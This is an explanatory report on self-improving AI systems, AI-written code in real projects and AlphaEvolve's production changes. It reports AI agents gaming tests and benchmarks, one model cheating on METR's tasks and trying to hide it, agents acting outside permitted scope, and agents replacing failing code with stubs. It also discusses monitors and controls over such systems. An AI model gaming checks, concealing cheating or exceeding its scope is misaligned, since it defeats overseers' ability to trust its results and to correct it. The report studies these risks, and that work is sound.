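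A rate of 2.4 per cent would matter little if the researchers wanted only the average score. But a search keeps the best one, and gaming pushes scores up. Suppose that a search tests 160 candidates and each has a 2.4 per cent chance of having gamed the test. About four will have done so on average, and there is a 98 per cent chance of at least one. If the honest scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points, the risk depends on how much gaming helps:

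| Points added by gaming | Chance that the top candidate gamed the test |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.4% |
| 5 | about 20% |
| 10 | about 60% |
| enough to beat every honest candidate | 98% |

A monitor that caught nine out of ten cases would reduce the rate to 0.24 per cent. There would still be about a one in three chance that at least one gamed candidate remained, and that candidate would win if gaming were effective enough.

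In Chen and colleagues' study, gaming seems to have helped little. Only one of the 39 attempts reached the top three on its leaderboard, and that was a lucky repeat of a method that already worked. None became a reported result. The count covers only the gaming that the monitor detected. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most cases, because such plans still tend to appear in Opus 4.8's reasoning, but warns that this may not be true of future models.

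The earlier study shows how hard it is to anticipate these attempts. Its agents found ways to extract some of the test answers and to exploit random variation between training runs. Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of this, and when they closed one loophole, the agents found others. Limiting the number of submissions helped only when the limit was extremely strict, about ten over hundreds of hours.

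### One model, three estimates

Gaming can also make it impossible to tell how capable a model is. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits faults in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the model also tried to hide its cheating.

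METR wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of task that it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. The answer depends on what happens to the runs in which the model cheated:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
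| Count as successes | more than 270 hours | not given |

The figures that exclude the runs come from Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*. Excluding them removed the data for several of the longest tasks, which were among the most informative, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains. METR does not consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post, which is a reason for some caution, although the findings are unflattering to OpenAI.

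How cheating is scored can change which candidate a self-improving system keeps. Suppose version A honestly solves 60 of 100 tasks, while version B honestly solves 50 and cheats on another 15. A wins 60 to 50 if cheating counts as failure, but B wins 65 to 60 if nobody notices the cheating. METR also believes that a scaffold's prompts and the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats. A system that rewrites its own prompts could therefore increase the rate of cheating by accident and keep the change because the score went up.

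### Protecting the tests and containing the agents

Chen and colleagues denied the agents permission to read the held-out data, checked each method's code before training and searched the logs afterwards. Wen and colleagues recommend testing any method an agent finds on entirely new datasets. These precautions add work to a search, and they depend on having a trustworthy test. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that much alignment research is hard to supervise, so automated work could contain serious errors that neither people nor agents notice. Chen and colleagues avoided much of this difficulty by choosing behaviours that already had benchmarks, and they make no claim about problems that lack them.

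AI laboratories, including OpenAI, paused some training in 2026 after agents acted outside their permitted scope. A developer's ability to contain its agents therefore also limits how much of a self-improvement loop it can run, regardless of its computing power.

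## AI-written code in working software projects

A self-improving system can keep a change because it passes a test. On a working software project, the change also has to satisfy the maintainers, who decide what goes into the code and look after it later. A developer or an agent submits the change as a pull request, and the maintainers either merge it or ask for corrections. They reject many changes that pass the tests.

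### Passing the tests and passing review

METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes a small trial with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The projects' own developers had needed 1.3 hours per task on average. The agent's code passed their tests 38 per cent of the time. METR's staff then read 15 of the submitted changes and judged that none could be merged as it stood, including the four that had passed every test:

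| Problem | 11 changes that failed the tests | 4 changes that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Core function wrong or missing | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests | 91% | 100% |
| Poor or missing documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other faults in code quality | 64% | 50% |

Apart from problems with the core function, most kinds of problem were about as common in passing changes as in failing ones. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a passing change acceptable, about a third of the time the original developers had spent on the whole task. But four changes is a very small sample, the reviewers were not maintainers, and both projects have strict standards.

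METR (2026) repeated the comparison in March on a larger scale, this time with maintainers. Four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 AI-written changes for tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Of these changes, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The changes came from five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR did not tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written each change.

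METR also showed the maintainers 47 human-written fixes that the projects had merged, to test how strict they were. The maintainers accepted only 68 per cent. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68, which raises a rate of 34 per cent to 50 per cent. The adjusted rates were still about 24 percentage points below the test scores on average, and METR concluded that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Without the adjustment, the gap is 35 points, which implies that the maintainers accepted a little under 40 per cent of the passing changes.

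The reasons for rejection differed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more cases where its passing code did not solve the reported problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality. GPT-5's code quality was substantially weaker than that of Anthropic's models.

The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer usually revises a change after the first review. METR expects that better instructions would remove many of the faults and does not claim to have found a fixed limit on what agents can do. The study was also lenient, because METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests. METR assumed that maintainers would reject every change that failed the benchmark's tests, although OpenAI found that some of those tests are too strict. METR checked 27 tasks and found only one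 where the tests had rejected a valid change.

Models released since September 2025 may do better. Acceptance by maintainers rose about 10 points a year more slowly than test scores did, but METR considers this weak evidence because the result depends on which models it includes. For a self-improving system, the size of the gap between acceptance and test scores matters more than the trend. A search that selects versions by test results does not select for readable or well-documented code, and could even drift away from it.

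### Five kinds of failure

A test checks only the cases its author thought of, and several kinds of fault can get past it. All but one of the examples below come from METR's trial or from Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. In May 2026, Claude agents translated Bun from the programming language Zig to Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026), by Bun's creator, describes the translation and the mistakes in it.

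**Wrong behaviour that the tests miss.** Bun's development server keeps a record of files to reload when a programmer edits them. The Zig code added a file to the record and checked the result in a single line, and the Rust code looked almost the same. In simplified form, it was:

```
debug_assert!(insert_stale(file) == expected);
```

Rust leaves debug assertions out of the version that users receive. The call that added the file was inside one, so it was left out too, and reloading worked in debugging builds but broke for some users.

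**A regression elsewhere.** Some text uses two bytes for each unit. Bun's Zig code ignored a stray byte at the end of such text, but the Rust function that replaced it stops the whole program if the number of bytes is odd. Files that used to open normally could therefore crash Bun. The repair rounds the length down to an even number:

```
buf[..buf.len() & !1]
```

**Errors hidden instead of handled.** When Sumner asked the agents to make all the code compile, they replaced some of the functions that would not compile with stubs, which are stand-ins that compile but do none of the work. The same fault can take other forms. In this invented example from a shop's software, the program carries on as if it had saved an order, whatever went wrong:

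```
try:
    save_order(order)
except Exception:
    pass
```

A test that only checks whether the program keeps running would pass.

**Duplicated or needlessly complex code.** One of METR's tasks was to cut a piece out of a text without splitting emoji that consist of several characters. The human developer called an existing function to count the visible characters. Claude wrote a new function to find the boundaries between them, and then added a check that can never succeed, because the count is always at least 1:

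```
count = breaks.length + 1;
if ( count === 0 ) return '';
```

The extra lines do no harm when the program runs, but every later programmer has to read them. Peer-reviewed evidence on this kind of fault is mixed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which open-source projects' code became more complex after they adopted Cursor, an AI code editor. It also cites a controlled experiment that found no penalty when other developers later extended code written with AI.

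**Security faults.** One piece of the translated code asked a library to close a data channel:

```
pipe.close(on_pipe_close)
```

The library finishes closing the channel a moment later, but Rust would already have released the channel's memory by then. The library would have used the released memory and then released it a second time. Attackers can sometimes exploit errors like this to take over a program. The compiler did not flag the fault, but a second Claude agent caught it in review before the merge. METR's studies do not count security faults separately, so they give no rate for them.

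### More changes and their results

He and colleagues studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged within a year. The study covers 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In early 2025, an active developer submitted an average of 21.2 pull requests a month. By April 2026, the average was 44.3, or 2.09 times as many. The company labelled about 90 per cent of pull requests as AI-written by then.

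AI probably accounts for only part of the increase. When He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of colleagues in the same months, they estimated a rise of 1.46 times. Two other methods gave average effects of 14 and 18 per cent, neither statistically significant by the usual standard. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with experience. Adopting AI raised output by about 44 per cent in repositories (stores of code for one project or part of one) created since 2022. In older ones the estimate was 12 per cent, which could be due to chance.

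The measures of quality changed little. He and colleagues call the merge rate "essentially flat", although the share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91 to 85 per cent. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change declined slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature.

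This is reasonable evidence against a sudden drop in quality. It is much weaker evidence that the code is sound, because developers undo or repair a change only after someone notices a fault. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss undiscovered defects, service failures and code that is hard to maintain.

The company's monthly spending on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. The April spending works out to roughly $19 per pull request, excluding the time people spent on writing or review.

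More pull requests do not necessarily mean more finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), whose findings MIT Sloan reported in September, estimate that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but releases by only 30 per cent, without a corresponding rise in downloads. At the upper estimate, coding activity per release more than doubled. The releases may have been larger, or the extra code may have waited for review or added little that users wanted.

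### The port of Bun to Rust

Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments. Sumner wanted to move it to Rust because the Rust compiler catches many of the memory errors that had been causing crashes. He estimates that the work would have taken three engineers a year. Claude agents did it in 11 days for about $165,000 at public prices, or 31 cents per original line. Up to 64 agents worked at once, using a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so the company has an interest in how the project is portrayed.

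Sumner began the port by spending about three hours with Claude writing a guide that matched common Zig patterns to their Rust equivalents. Agents then worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory. After a trial on three files, the agents translated all 1,448. One agent wrote each change, two others received only the changed code and instructions to find faults in it, and a fourth applied the corrections.

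None of the translated code worked at first. The agents cleared about 16,000 compiler errors and then started on the failing tests. Two days after the first full test run, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. On 14 May, every test passed on all six platforms and Sumner merged the new version.

The agents had unusually good material to check their work against. On Linux, Bun's test suite contains more than 60,000 tests with about 1.4 million individual checks. The tests are written in TypeScript, so they work whatever language Bun is written in. The agents could also look at the old program to see what the new one was supposed to do, down to small details. A team building new software would have neither of these advantages.

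Sumner was the only engineer supervising, and he spent most of the 11 days reading the agents' output and looking for problems. Within two minutes of the first attempt to translate all the files, agents sharing a copy of the code began to disrupt one another's unfinished work, and he had to forbid the commands responsible. When the agents started writing stubs, he told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation. He preferred to correct the instructions that had led to a fault rather than repair the code by hand, because the agents might otherwise have repeated the fault in hundreds of files.

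By 8 July, the team had found and fixed 19 regressions. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. Another occurred because an agent set the size of a storage block to 64, where the original used 2,048, and left a comment that a later stage would supply the proper value, which never happened. This reduced the number of long file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects exceeded the new limit.

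The new version of Bun fixed 128 bugs that Sumner's team could reproduce in the old one. Claude Code switched to it on 17 June, and Sumner reports that it started 10 per cent faster on Linux but that hardly anyone noticed any other change. Willison (2026) found the version number of the still unreleased Bun in his own copy of Claude Code. Prisma, which runs customers' programs on Bun, found that the new version behaved better than the old one under its conditions. But it warned that the translated code still needed review, and that the parts where Rust's memory checks do not fully apply needed an audit.

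The count of 19 regressions dates from before most users had the new version. Bun (2026) published the stable release on 20 August, 14 weeks after the merge. *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* (Piirainen) lists missed release dates beginning with 7 July. The release also contained many new features, so the port may not have caused all of the delay. In October, *Bun v1.4.3* (Sumner, 2026) announced fixes for another 166 issues, but a program of this size always has some issues, so the total does not measure faults from the port.

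Critics also said that some tests had been changed so that the Rust version would pass, according to Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust*. Sumner states that the team didn't skip or delete any tests, which leaves open whether anyone edited them. Someone outside the project could settle most of that argument by running the old test suite unchanged.

### Figures from Anthropic and OpenAI

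The companies that build coding agents also use them on their own software. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Yet Anthropic has not found that AI has caused a sustained doubling in its pace of progress. Both findings are self-reported.

They are compatible, because writing code is only part of the work. If it takes 30 per cent of the time on a project and AI reduces this to nothing, the project takes 70 per cent as long and is 1.43 times as fast. To double the pace, AI would have to eliminate half of the total time, which includes choosing what to build, waiting for experiments and checking results. The share of code that a model writes also does not show how much of that code was difficult.

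OpenAI's figures are also self-reported. Help Net Security reported in September 2026 that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks by the company's agents had needed human intervention. Many of those tasks might have failed in a loop that ran unattended overnight.

### How faults accumulate

A small risk in each change becomes a large one over a long series. If every accepted change has the same chance *p* of containing an unnoticed fault, and the faults are independent, then:

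chance that all *n* changes are sound = (1 − *p*)^*n*

With a 2 per cent chance of a fault, 50 changes are all sound only 36 per cent of the time. The 2 per cent is an illustration, not a measured rate:

| Chance of a fault per change | 10 changes | 50 changes | 100 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 98% | 90% | 82% |
| 1% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 2% | 82% | 36% | 13% |
| 5% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% |

Faults are independent when a fault in one change doesn't affect the likelihood of a fault in another. Real faults often share a cause, such as a misunderstanding that an agent repeats in several files. Suppose that the 50 changes form ten groups of five, and that each group has a 2 per cent chance of being faulty throughout. The expected number of faults is still one, but the chance of having none rises to 82 per cent, and each faulty group has five faults to repair.

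Because each accepted version of a self-improving system writes or supports the next, a damaged search tool or a misleading instruction could also make every later change riskier. A validity check can easily catch the most serious cases, in which an agent can no longer edit files, but a tool that returns slightly incomplete results is harder to detect this way.

Later repairs lower the number of faults. Suppose that, with each new change, somebody has a 5 per cent chance of finding and properly repairing any given hidden fault. The chance that no fault remains after 50 changes is then about 69 per cent instead of 36, and the expected number of hidden faults levels off at 0.02 / 0.05, or 0.4.

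But many faults come to light through use and over time, and this doesn't happen faster just because an agent writes changes faster. If changes arrive twice as fast while people find faults at the same rate per week, the chance of repair per change falls to 2.5 per cent. The expected number of hidden faults then levels off at 0.8, double the earlier level, even though each change is no worse.

At the company that He and colleagues studied, developers using AI heavily submitted an estimated 2.6 times as many bug fixes as before, compared with 1.8 times as many pull requests of all kinds. The researchers could not tell whether the additional fixes were for old faults or for new ones in AI-written code.

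### Too few reviewers

A careful reviewer can catch faults that tests miss, but the number of reviewers does not grow as fast as the amount of code. At the company, the volume of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to review.

The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent. If the 89 per cent applies to the same starting period as the volume figures, the number that nobody reviewed rose about ninefold. The share of pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer also fell, from 39 to 21 per cent. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but approved twice as many without comment.

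Public code shows a similar pattern. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79 per cent of merged open-source pull requests written by a person with AI had received no review or comment from anyone else. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers repositories from 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80 per cent of the pull requests without traces of AI. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with traces of AI.

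That gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor. He and colleagues likewise found that AI-written pull requests were no less likely to get a human review than others by the same author in the same month. The difference therefore seems to come mainly from who submits the changes and how they work. For the contributors that *Comprehension Audits* calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50 per cent in early 2024, before agents were in use, to below 30 per cent. These contributors were already the least reviewed before the fall.

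AI-written changes also took about 20 per cent longer to get from the first human review to the merge than other changes of similar size by the same author, and they drew about 9 per cent more human comments. They did not go through more rounds of revision, so He and colleagues think reviewers were reading more closely rather than sending back worse code.

Companies have responded by having AI review the code too. At the company in the study, the share of pull requests with an automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. He and colleagues found no rise in reverted changes over the same period, but note that researchers have only begun to evaluate these reviewers. A high merge rate is weaker evidence of quality when the standard for merging has changed.

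The port of Bun is better evidence that AI review finds real faults, since Sumner gives examples of faults it caught that the compiler had accepted. He kept the reviewing agents separate from the one that wrote the code so that they would not adopt its reasoning. Two such reviewers examined every line, but at least 19 regressions still got through both the reviews and the tests.

A second reviewer adds less if it misses the same faults as the first. Suppose that each code change has a 2 per cent risk of containing a fault, and that each reviewer catches 70 per cent of faults. If the reviewers' mistakes are independent, together they catch 91 per cent of faults. This reduces the risk per change to about 0.2 per cent, and the chance that 50 changes are all sound is 91 per cent. If both reviewers miss exactly the same faults, they still catch only 70 per cent, and the chance that all 50 changes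 are sound is 74 per cent. Two copies of one model probably fall somewhere in between. Code that looks correct in both Zig and Rust but behaves differently in each could mislead both copies.

If the second reviewer were a different model, the two might miss fewer of the same faults, though neither Sumner nor He and colleagues tested this. Developers could measure the overlap by planting known faults in a sample of changes and counting how many each reviewer misses and how many both miss.

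Human attention is then still needed, and somebody has to decide where to direct it. He and colleagues recommend that companies choose in advance which changes may go in without human review, and keep track of the code that people no longer read. This choice is already urgent at Bun, where Piirainen counted more than 5,000 open pull requests and about 15,800 commits (saved sets of changes) by the project's bot in a single month, compared with 790 by Sumner. Reviewing each of the bot's commits for five minutes would take about 1,300 hours, a month's full-time work for eight people.

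## AlphaEvolve at Google and the release of machine-found changes into live systems

AlphaEvolve can try thousands of changes to a piece of code, and people review only the best. Google DeepMind presented it in May 2025 and reported that some of its changes were already running in Google's data centres. It avoids much of the uncertainty that affects self-improving agents because each search aims to improve the code's performance on a single measurable task.

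### A fixed program and a changing population

To use AlphaEvolve, an engineer supplies a working program, however crude, and an evaluator, which is code that runs each candidate version of the program and returns one or more numbers. AlphaEvolve may change only the blocks marked with special comments.

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system evolves programs in a loop. AlphaEvolve picks a parent program from a database and puts it into a prompt with some earlier programs as inspiration, along with all their scores. One of Google's Gemini models returns a change, written as old code to find and new code to replace it. AlphaEvolve applies the change, the evaluator scores the result, and promising programs join the database. The models and the code that runs the search stay the same, although AlphaEvolve can evolve some of the instructions in its prompts.

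The database has to preserve varied programs as well as high-scoring ones. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), it balances a program's score against differences in features such as length and complexity. Improvements can then build on one another. One program for finding faster ways to multiply matrices resulted from 15 successive changes. In two experiments, repeatedly asking the models to improve the same starting program gave clearly worse results than building on programs generated earlier.

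### Scoring in stages

AlphaEvolve can test candidate programs in stages of increasing difficulty. A new program first runs on a small scale, which exposes crashes and other obvious faults. Programs that pass move on to the main test cases, and they reach each later group only if they did well enough in all the earlier ones.

Suppose that a search tries 1,000 rules for assigning jobs to computers, and that a full simulation of one rule takes 100 compute-hours:

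| Stage | Compute-hours per rule | Rules tested | Total compute-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick run to find crashes | 0.01 | 1,000 | 10 |
| One day in one data centre | 0.5 | 600 | 300 |
| One week in ten data centres | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Full simulation | 100 | 10 | 1,000 |

The staged search takes 2,310 compute-hours, compared with 100,000 for running the full simulation on every rule. As in the Darwin Gödel Machine, an early stage can eliminate a good candidate. For example, a rule that works best when data centres are nearly full could get an average score if it is first tested on a day with little demand.

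The evaluator also needs a rule for scoring programs that give wrong answers. Google Cloud's *Quantify the optimization target* advises giving a wrong program a failing score however fast it runs. Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* recommends partial credit, because a program that passes four of five tests is closer to correct than one that passes none. An evaluator can do both by ranking wrong programs by the number of tests they pass and placing them all below the correct ones. A separate model can grade qualities that are hard to calculate, such as simplicity.

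### How many candidates a search needs

According to Novikov and colleagues, AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of model-written candidates, whereas its predecessor, FunSearch, used millions. This makes it feasible to spend around 100 compute-hours evaluating each one. A thousand such evaluations would take 100,000 compute-hours. Novikov and colleagues give no totals for the searches behind Google's production changes.

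Outside companies can now run such searches. *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025) introduced a private preview of the service, and general release followed in July 2026. Open-source programs such as OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve take a similar approach, according to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025).

Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference* gives a default of 100 candidates per search and a maximum of 100,000. A search can last up to seven days, with up to 30 candidates in progress at once, and Google Cloud recommends stopping any evaluation after 30 minutes. If every evaluation took the full half-hour, a week-long search could get through about 10,000 candidates. Reaching 100,000 in that time would require evaluations to average about three minutes.

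Customers' searches have varied widely in size. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026), in *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*, report 200 iterations at the online shop Coolblue, about 500 evaluations at Old Dominion University, and nearly 6,000 candidates over three weeks at the payments company Klarna. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius do not give the cost of any of these searches.

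### Changes that reached production

Google has reported gains in several parts of its own computing systems. In the table, a kernel is a small program tuned to particular hardware, and a TPU is a chip that Google designs for AI:

| Change | Reported gain | Checks | Reported status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule for assigning jobs to computers | recovers 0.7% of computing capacity | simulator, then unseen recent data | live in all data centres |
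| Kernel for training Gemini | 23% faster, cutting training time by 1% | matrix sizes not used in the search | live |
| Arithmetic circuit in a TPU | no figure | verification methods and chip designers | part of a chip then in development |
| Attention kernel for running a model | 32% faster | random inputs, then human experts | no deployment reported |

The Gemini kernel multiplies large matrices by splitting them into blocks, and AlphaEvolve changed only the rule for choosing the block sizes. The arithmetic stayed the same, so a poor rule could slow training but not make the results wrong. If a 23 per cent speedup saves 1 per cent of training time, the kernel accounts for about 5 per cent of that time. Google's accounts differ on how much work the search saved. Novikov and colleagues write that it replaced several months of engineering with days of automated experiments, while Google DeepMind's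 *AlphaEvolve* (2025) gives the engineering time as weeks.

The circuit change removed unnecessary bits. Design software used later in the process found the same saving independently, so the chip would probably have turned out much the same without AlphaEvolve. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes the system as a regular tool for designing TPUs and reports that a change to Spanner, a Google database, reduced the data written to storage per request by 20 per cent.

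All these figures come from Google, and outsiders cannot check them without access to its systems. Novikov and colleagues give no margin of error for the 0.7 per cent gain and do not explain how Google separated the rule's effect from changes in the jobs themselves. But Google measured the gain in live use, which makes it more relevant to production than a benchmark score.

With the faster kernel, AlphaEvolve has also sped up the training of the kind of model it runs on. Novikov and colleagues call such gains moderate, and each round of this feedback takes months.

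### A scheduling rule from simulator to live use

Borg, the software that manages Google's data centres, decides which computer should run each job. A computer that has run out of memory can't take another job even if half its processors are idle, so a good rule tries to use up both together. AlphaEvolve started from Google's existing rule and found this one:

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Here c is the share of a computer's free processor capacity that the job would take, and m is the share of its free memory. Borg prefers the computer with the highest score, though it also considers other objectives. Suppose that a job needs 2 processors and 8 gigabytes of memory:

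| Computer | Free processors | Free memory | c | m | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 32 GB | 0.25 | 0.25 | −2.5 |
| B | 4 | 80 GB | 0.50 | 0.10 | −5.8 |

The rule assigns the job to A, where it would take equal shares of the free processors and memory. On B, the job would take half the free processors but only a tenth of the free memory, and much of the remaining memory might then go unused.

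During the search, a simulator based on past records of Google's jobs and computers scored AlphaEvolve's candidate rules. Google then tested the chosen rule on recent data that the search had not used. It beat the rule in production, so Google released it to the whole fleet. Measurements after the release confirmed the simulator's results. Novikov and colleagues do not mention an earlier trial in a few data centres, although Google may have run one. By May 2025, the rule had been live for more than a year.

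A mistake in the rule could have done only limited harm, because the rule just ranks computers that Borg has already found to be available and able to run the job. A bad ranking would waste capacity, but it would not send a job to a computer that couldn't run it.

Google preferred AlphaEvolve to deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network by trial and error, partly because AlphaEvolve's solution performed better. Google also wanted code that its engineers could read, because such code is easier to predict, debug and deploy. An engineer can work out from the formula why it selects a particular computer, or what it would do with an unusual job. This would be harder with a neural network, which spreads the decision across many weights.

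### Why these changes are easier to judge and undo

Google could express each goal as a number, such as running time or recovered capacity. These numbers are usually less noisy than a coding agent's benchmark score. Google Cloud tells customers to make their evaluators deterministic, so that the same program with the same input always gets the same score. Timings on real hardware still vary somewhat, but engineers can repeat the measurements.

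Choosing what the evaluator should measure takes skill. Coolblue wanted to keep enough goods in stock, so its evaluator combined forecasting errors over 7 and 28 days and added a strict penalty for predicting too little demand. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* warns that AlphaEvolve may exploit loopholes in an evaluator by finding inputs that produce falsely high scores, and recommends checking the top-scoring results on held-out data.

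Setting up an AlphaEvolve search can take from hours to months. Google DeepMind's 2025 announcement reports that researchers set up most of their mathematics experiments within hours. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

The part that changes is also small. Google Cloud recommends keeping the whole program under about 5,000 lines, and AlphaEvolve edits only the marked blocks. The scheduling formula takes up a few lines and stores no data, so Google could put the old rule back without losing anything. But nobody can restore the old circuit after a factory has made a chip, so Google had good reason to verify that change before production.

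An agent that edits its own general behaviour usually meets none of these conditions. No single number measures whether it has become more useful to its users, and benchmarks are noisy, sometimes faulty substitutes. A one-line change to its instructions can affect every task it does.

Suppose an agent changes its own instructions so that it stops asking questions whenever it can make a reasonable assumption. It may finish more benchmark tasks, where nobody can answer questions. But an accountant who asks for last year's figures could receive those for the calendar year when she needed the tax year, and might not notice. The agent also has no equivalent of Borg to limit its choices to safe ones, unless the developer builds one, and it may act on its new instructions before anyone restores the old ones.

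### When a search pays for itself

A search is worth its cost if:

saving per use × number of uses > search cost + review cost + release cost

Dividing the total cost by the saving per use gives the number of uses needed to break even. A $22,000 search, the price of a Darwin Gödel Machine run on SWE-bench, that saves 20 cents a task would need 110,000 tasks, even if review and release were free. Less favourable assumptions raise the number quickly. Each row below adds to the one before it:

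| Assumption | Calculation | Tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| Search cost only | $22,000 / $0.20 | 110,000 |
| Review and release cost $8,000 | $30,000 / $0.20 | 150,000 |
| Only half of searches succeed | $52,000 / $0.20 | 260,000 |
| The true saving is 12 cents | $52,000 / $0.12 | about 433,000 |

When half the searches fail, the gains from each successful search have to cover the cost of two. The last row accounts for the possibility that luck may have inflated the winning score.

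Building the evaluator may cost more than the search. Three months of full-time work by one expert, or about 500 hours, would cost $75,000 at $150 an hour. With that added to the $22,000, the developer would need 485,000 tasks to break even, before paying for review and release.

Many changes raise an agent's success rate without making it cheaper to run. For these, the saving per use is the rise in the success rate multiplied by the value of a success, minus any extra running cost. If the success rate rises by 10 percentage points, each success is worth $5, and each task costs 20 cents more to run, the saving is 0.10 × $5 − $0.20, or 30 cents. At that rate, it would take about 73,000 tasks to recover the cost of a $22,000 search.

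The tasks also have to arrive before the change becomes outdated. At 1,000 tasks a day, 110,000 tasks take almost four months to arrive. Google Cloud changed AlphaEvolve's default model three times between the end of June and the end of October 2026. An improved scaffold may still help with a newer model, but the developer would have to test it again.

Very large companies would recover the cost of a search fastest. If a company spends $1 billion a year on computing and can use all the capacity it recovers, a 0.7 per cent saving is worth $7 million a year. That would cover a $22,000 search in little more than a day. A company that spends $100,000 a year would save $700 a year and need 31 years to cover the same search.

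### Controlling a release

Before a self-changing system goes live, its developer has to decide which parts the system may not edit. These should include the evaluator, the logs, the agent's permissions, and the software that releases and restores versions. The agent should have no write access to any of them, because an instruction alone did not protect the detector in the Darwin Gödel Machine.

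Google Cloud's AlphaEvolve service proposes programs and receives their scores, but customers run the evaluator separately, on computers they choose. Google Cloud advises them to scan each candidate program before running it and to reject certain commands, including ones that execute newly generated code.

In a staged release, a few users get the new version first while everyone else keeps the old one. If an agent handles 20,000 tasks a day and its new version ruins one task in 1,000, releasing that version to everyone at once will ruin about 20 tasks a day. If only 1 per cent of users get it, the new version will handle about 200 tasks a day, and the chance of seeing even one failure on the first day is 18 per cent.

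Raising that chance to 95 per cent takes about 3,000 tasks, or 15 days. By then the new version will have ruined about three tasks, compared with 300 in a full release. But a system that wrote several new versions a day would produce them much faster than the developer could test them this way.

Monitoring is most informative when it compares the old and new versions over the same hours, because a change in customers' requests or in the model provider's service can affect both. It should cover what the search did not try to improve, such as complaints, users' corrections and running costs. The developer can set limits in advance and have software outside the agent's control switch back to the old version if the new one exceeds them. People will still need to check a sample of the work for mistakes that users don't notice, such as the wrong tax year, and reviewers may already have too much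 to read.

### Restoring an earlier version

To restore an earlier version of an agent, a developer needs its code, prompts, tools, settings and model. The model may no longer be available, as the SIFT team found with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If the agent has since changed its model's weights, the developer needs a saved copy of the old ones.

Restoring an earlier version is even harder when the system has also changed its memory or data. Suppose a customer-service agent changes its own code on Monday and starts recording customers' preferences in a new format. It also wrongly concludes from one case that refunds over $50 need no approval, and saves this as a note to itself. On Thursday, the developer restores Sunday's code. The old version can't read the new records, but it can read the note, so it may keep paying those refunds without approval.

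The developer could restore Sunday's memory as well. This would remove the note, but it would also erase everything customers had told the agent since then. It wouldn't recover the refunds the agent had already paid.

Some preparation reduces these problems. The developer can save a copy of the memory with every version and label each new entry with the version that wrote it, so that only the suspect entries have to be deleted. New records can stay in a format that the old version can read until the trial is over. Payments, messages and deletions are harder to reverse, so the developer could require a person's approval before the most serious ones during a trial.

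### Changes that go live without approval

People remain involved in the releases that Google and its customers describe. Chip designers validated the TPU circuit, and human experts checked the faster attention kernel. A director at JetBrains, which makes programming tools, told Google that "Engineers still own the benchmark, review, and release decision." The Darwin Gödel Machine, SICA, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, SIFT and ELITE changed themselves in research experiments, not in services with customers. None of these examples is a documented case of a live system that releases changes to itself without human approval, though a company could be running one privately.

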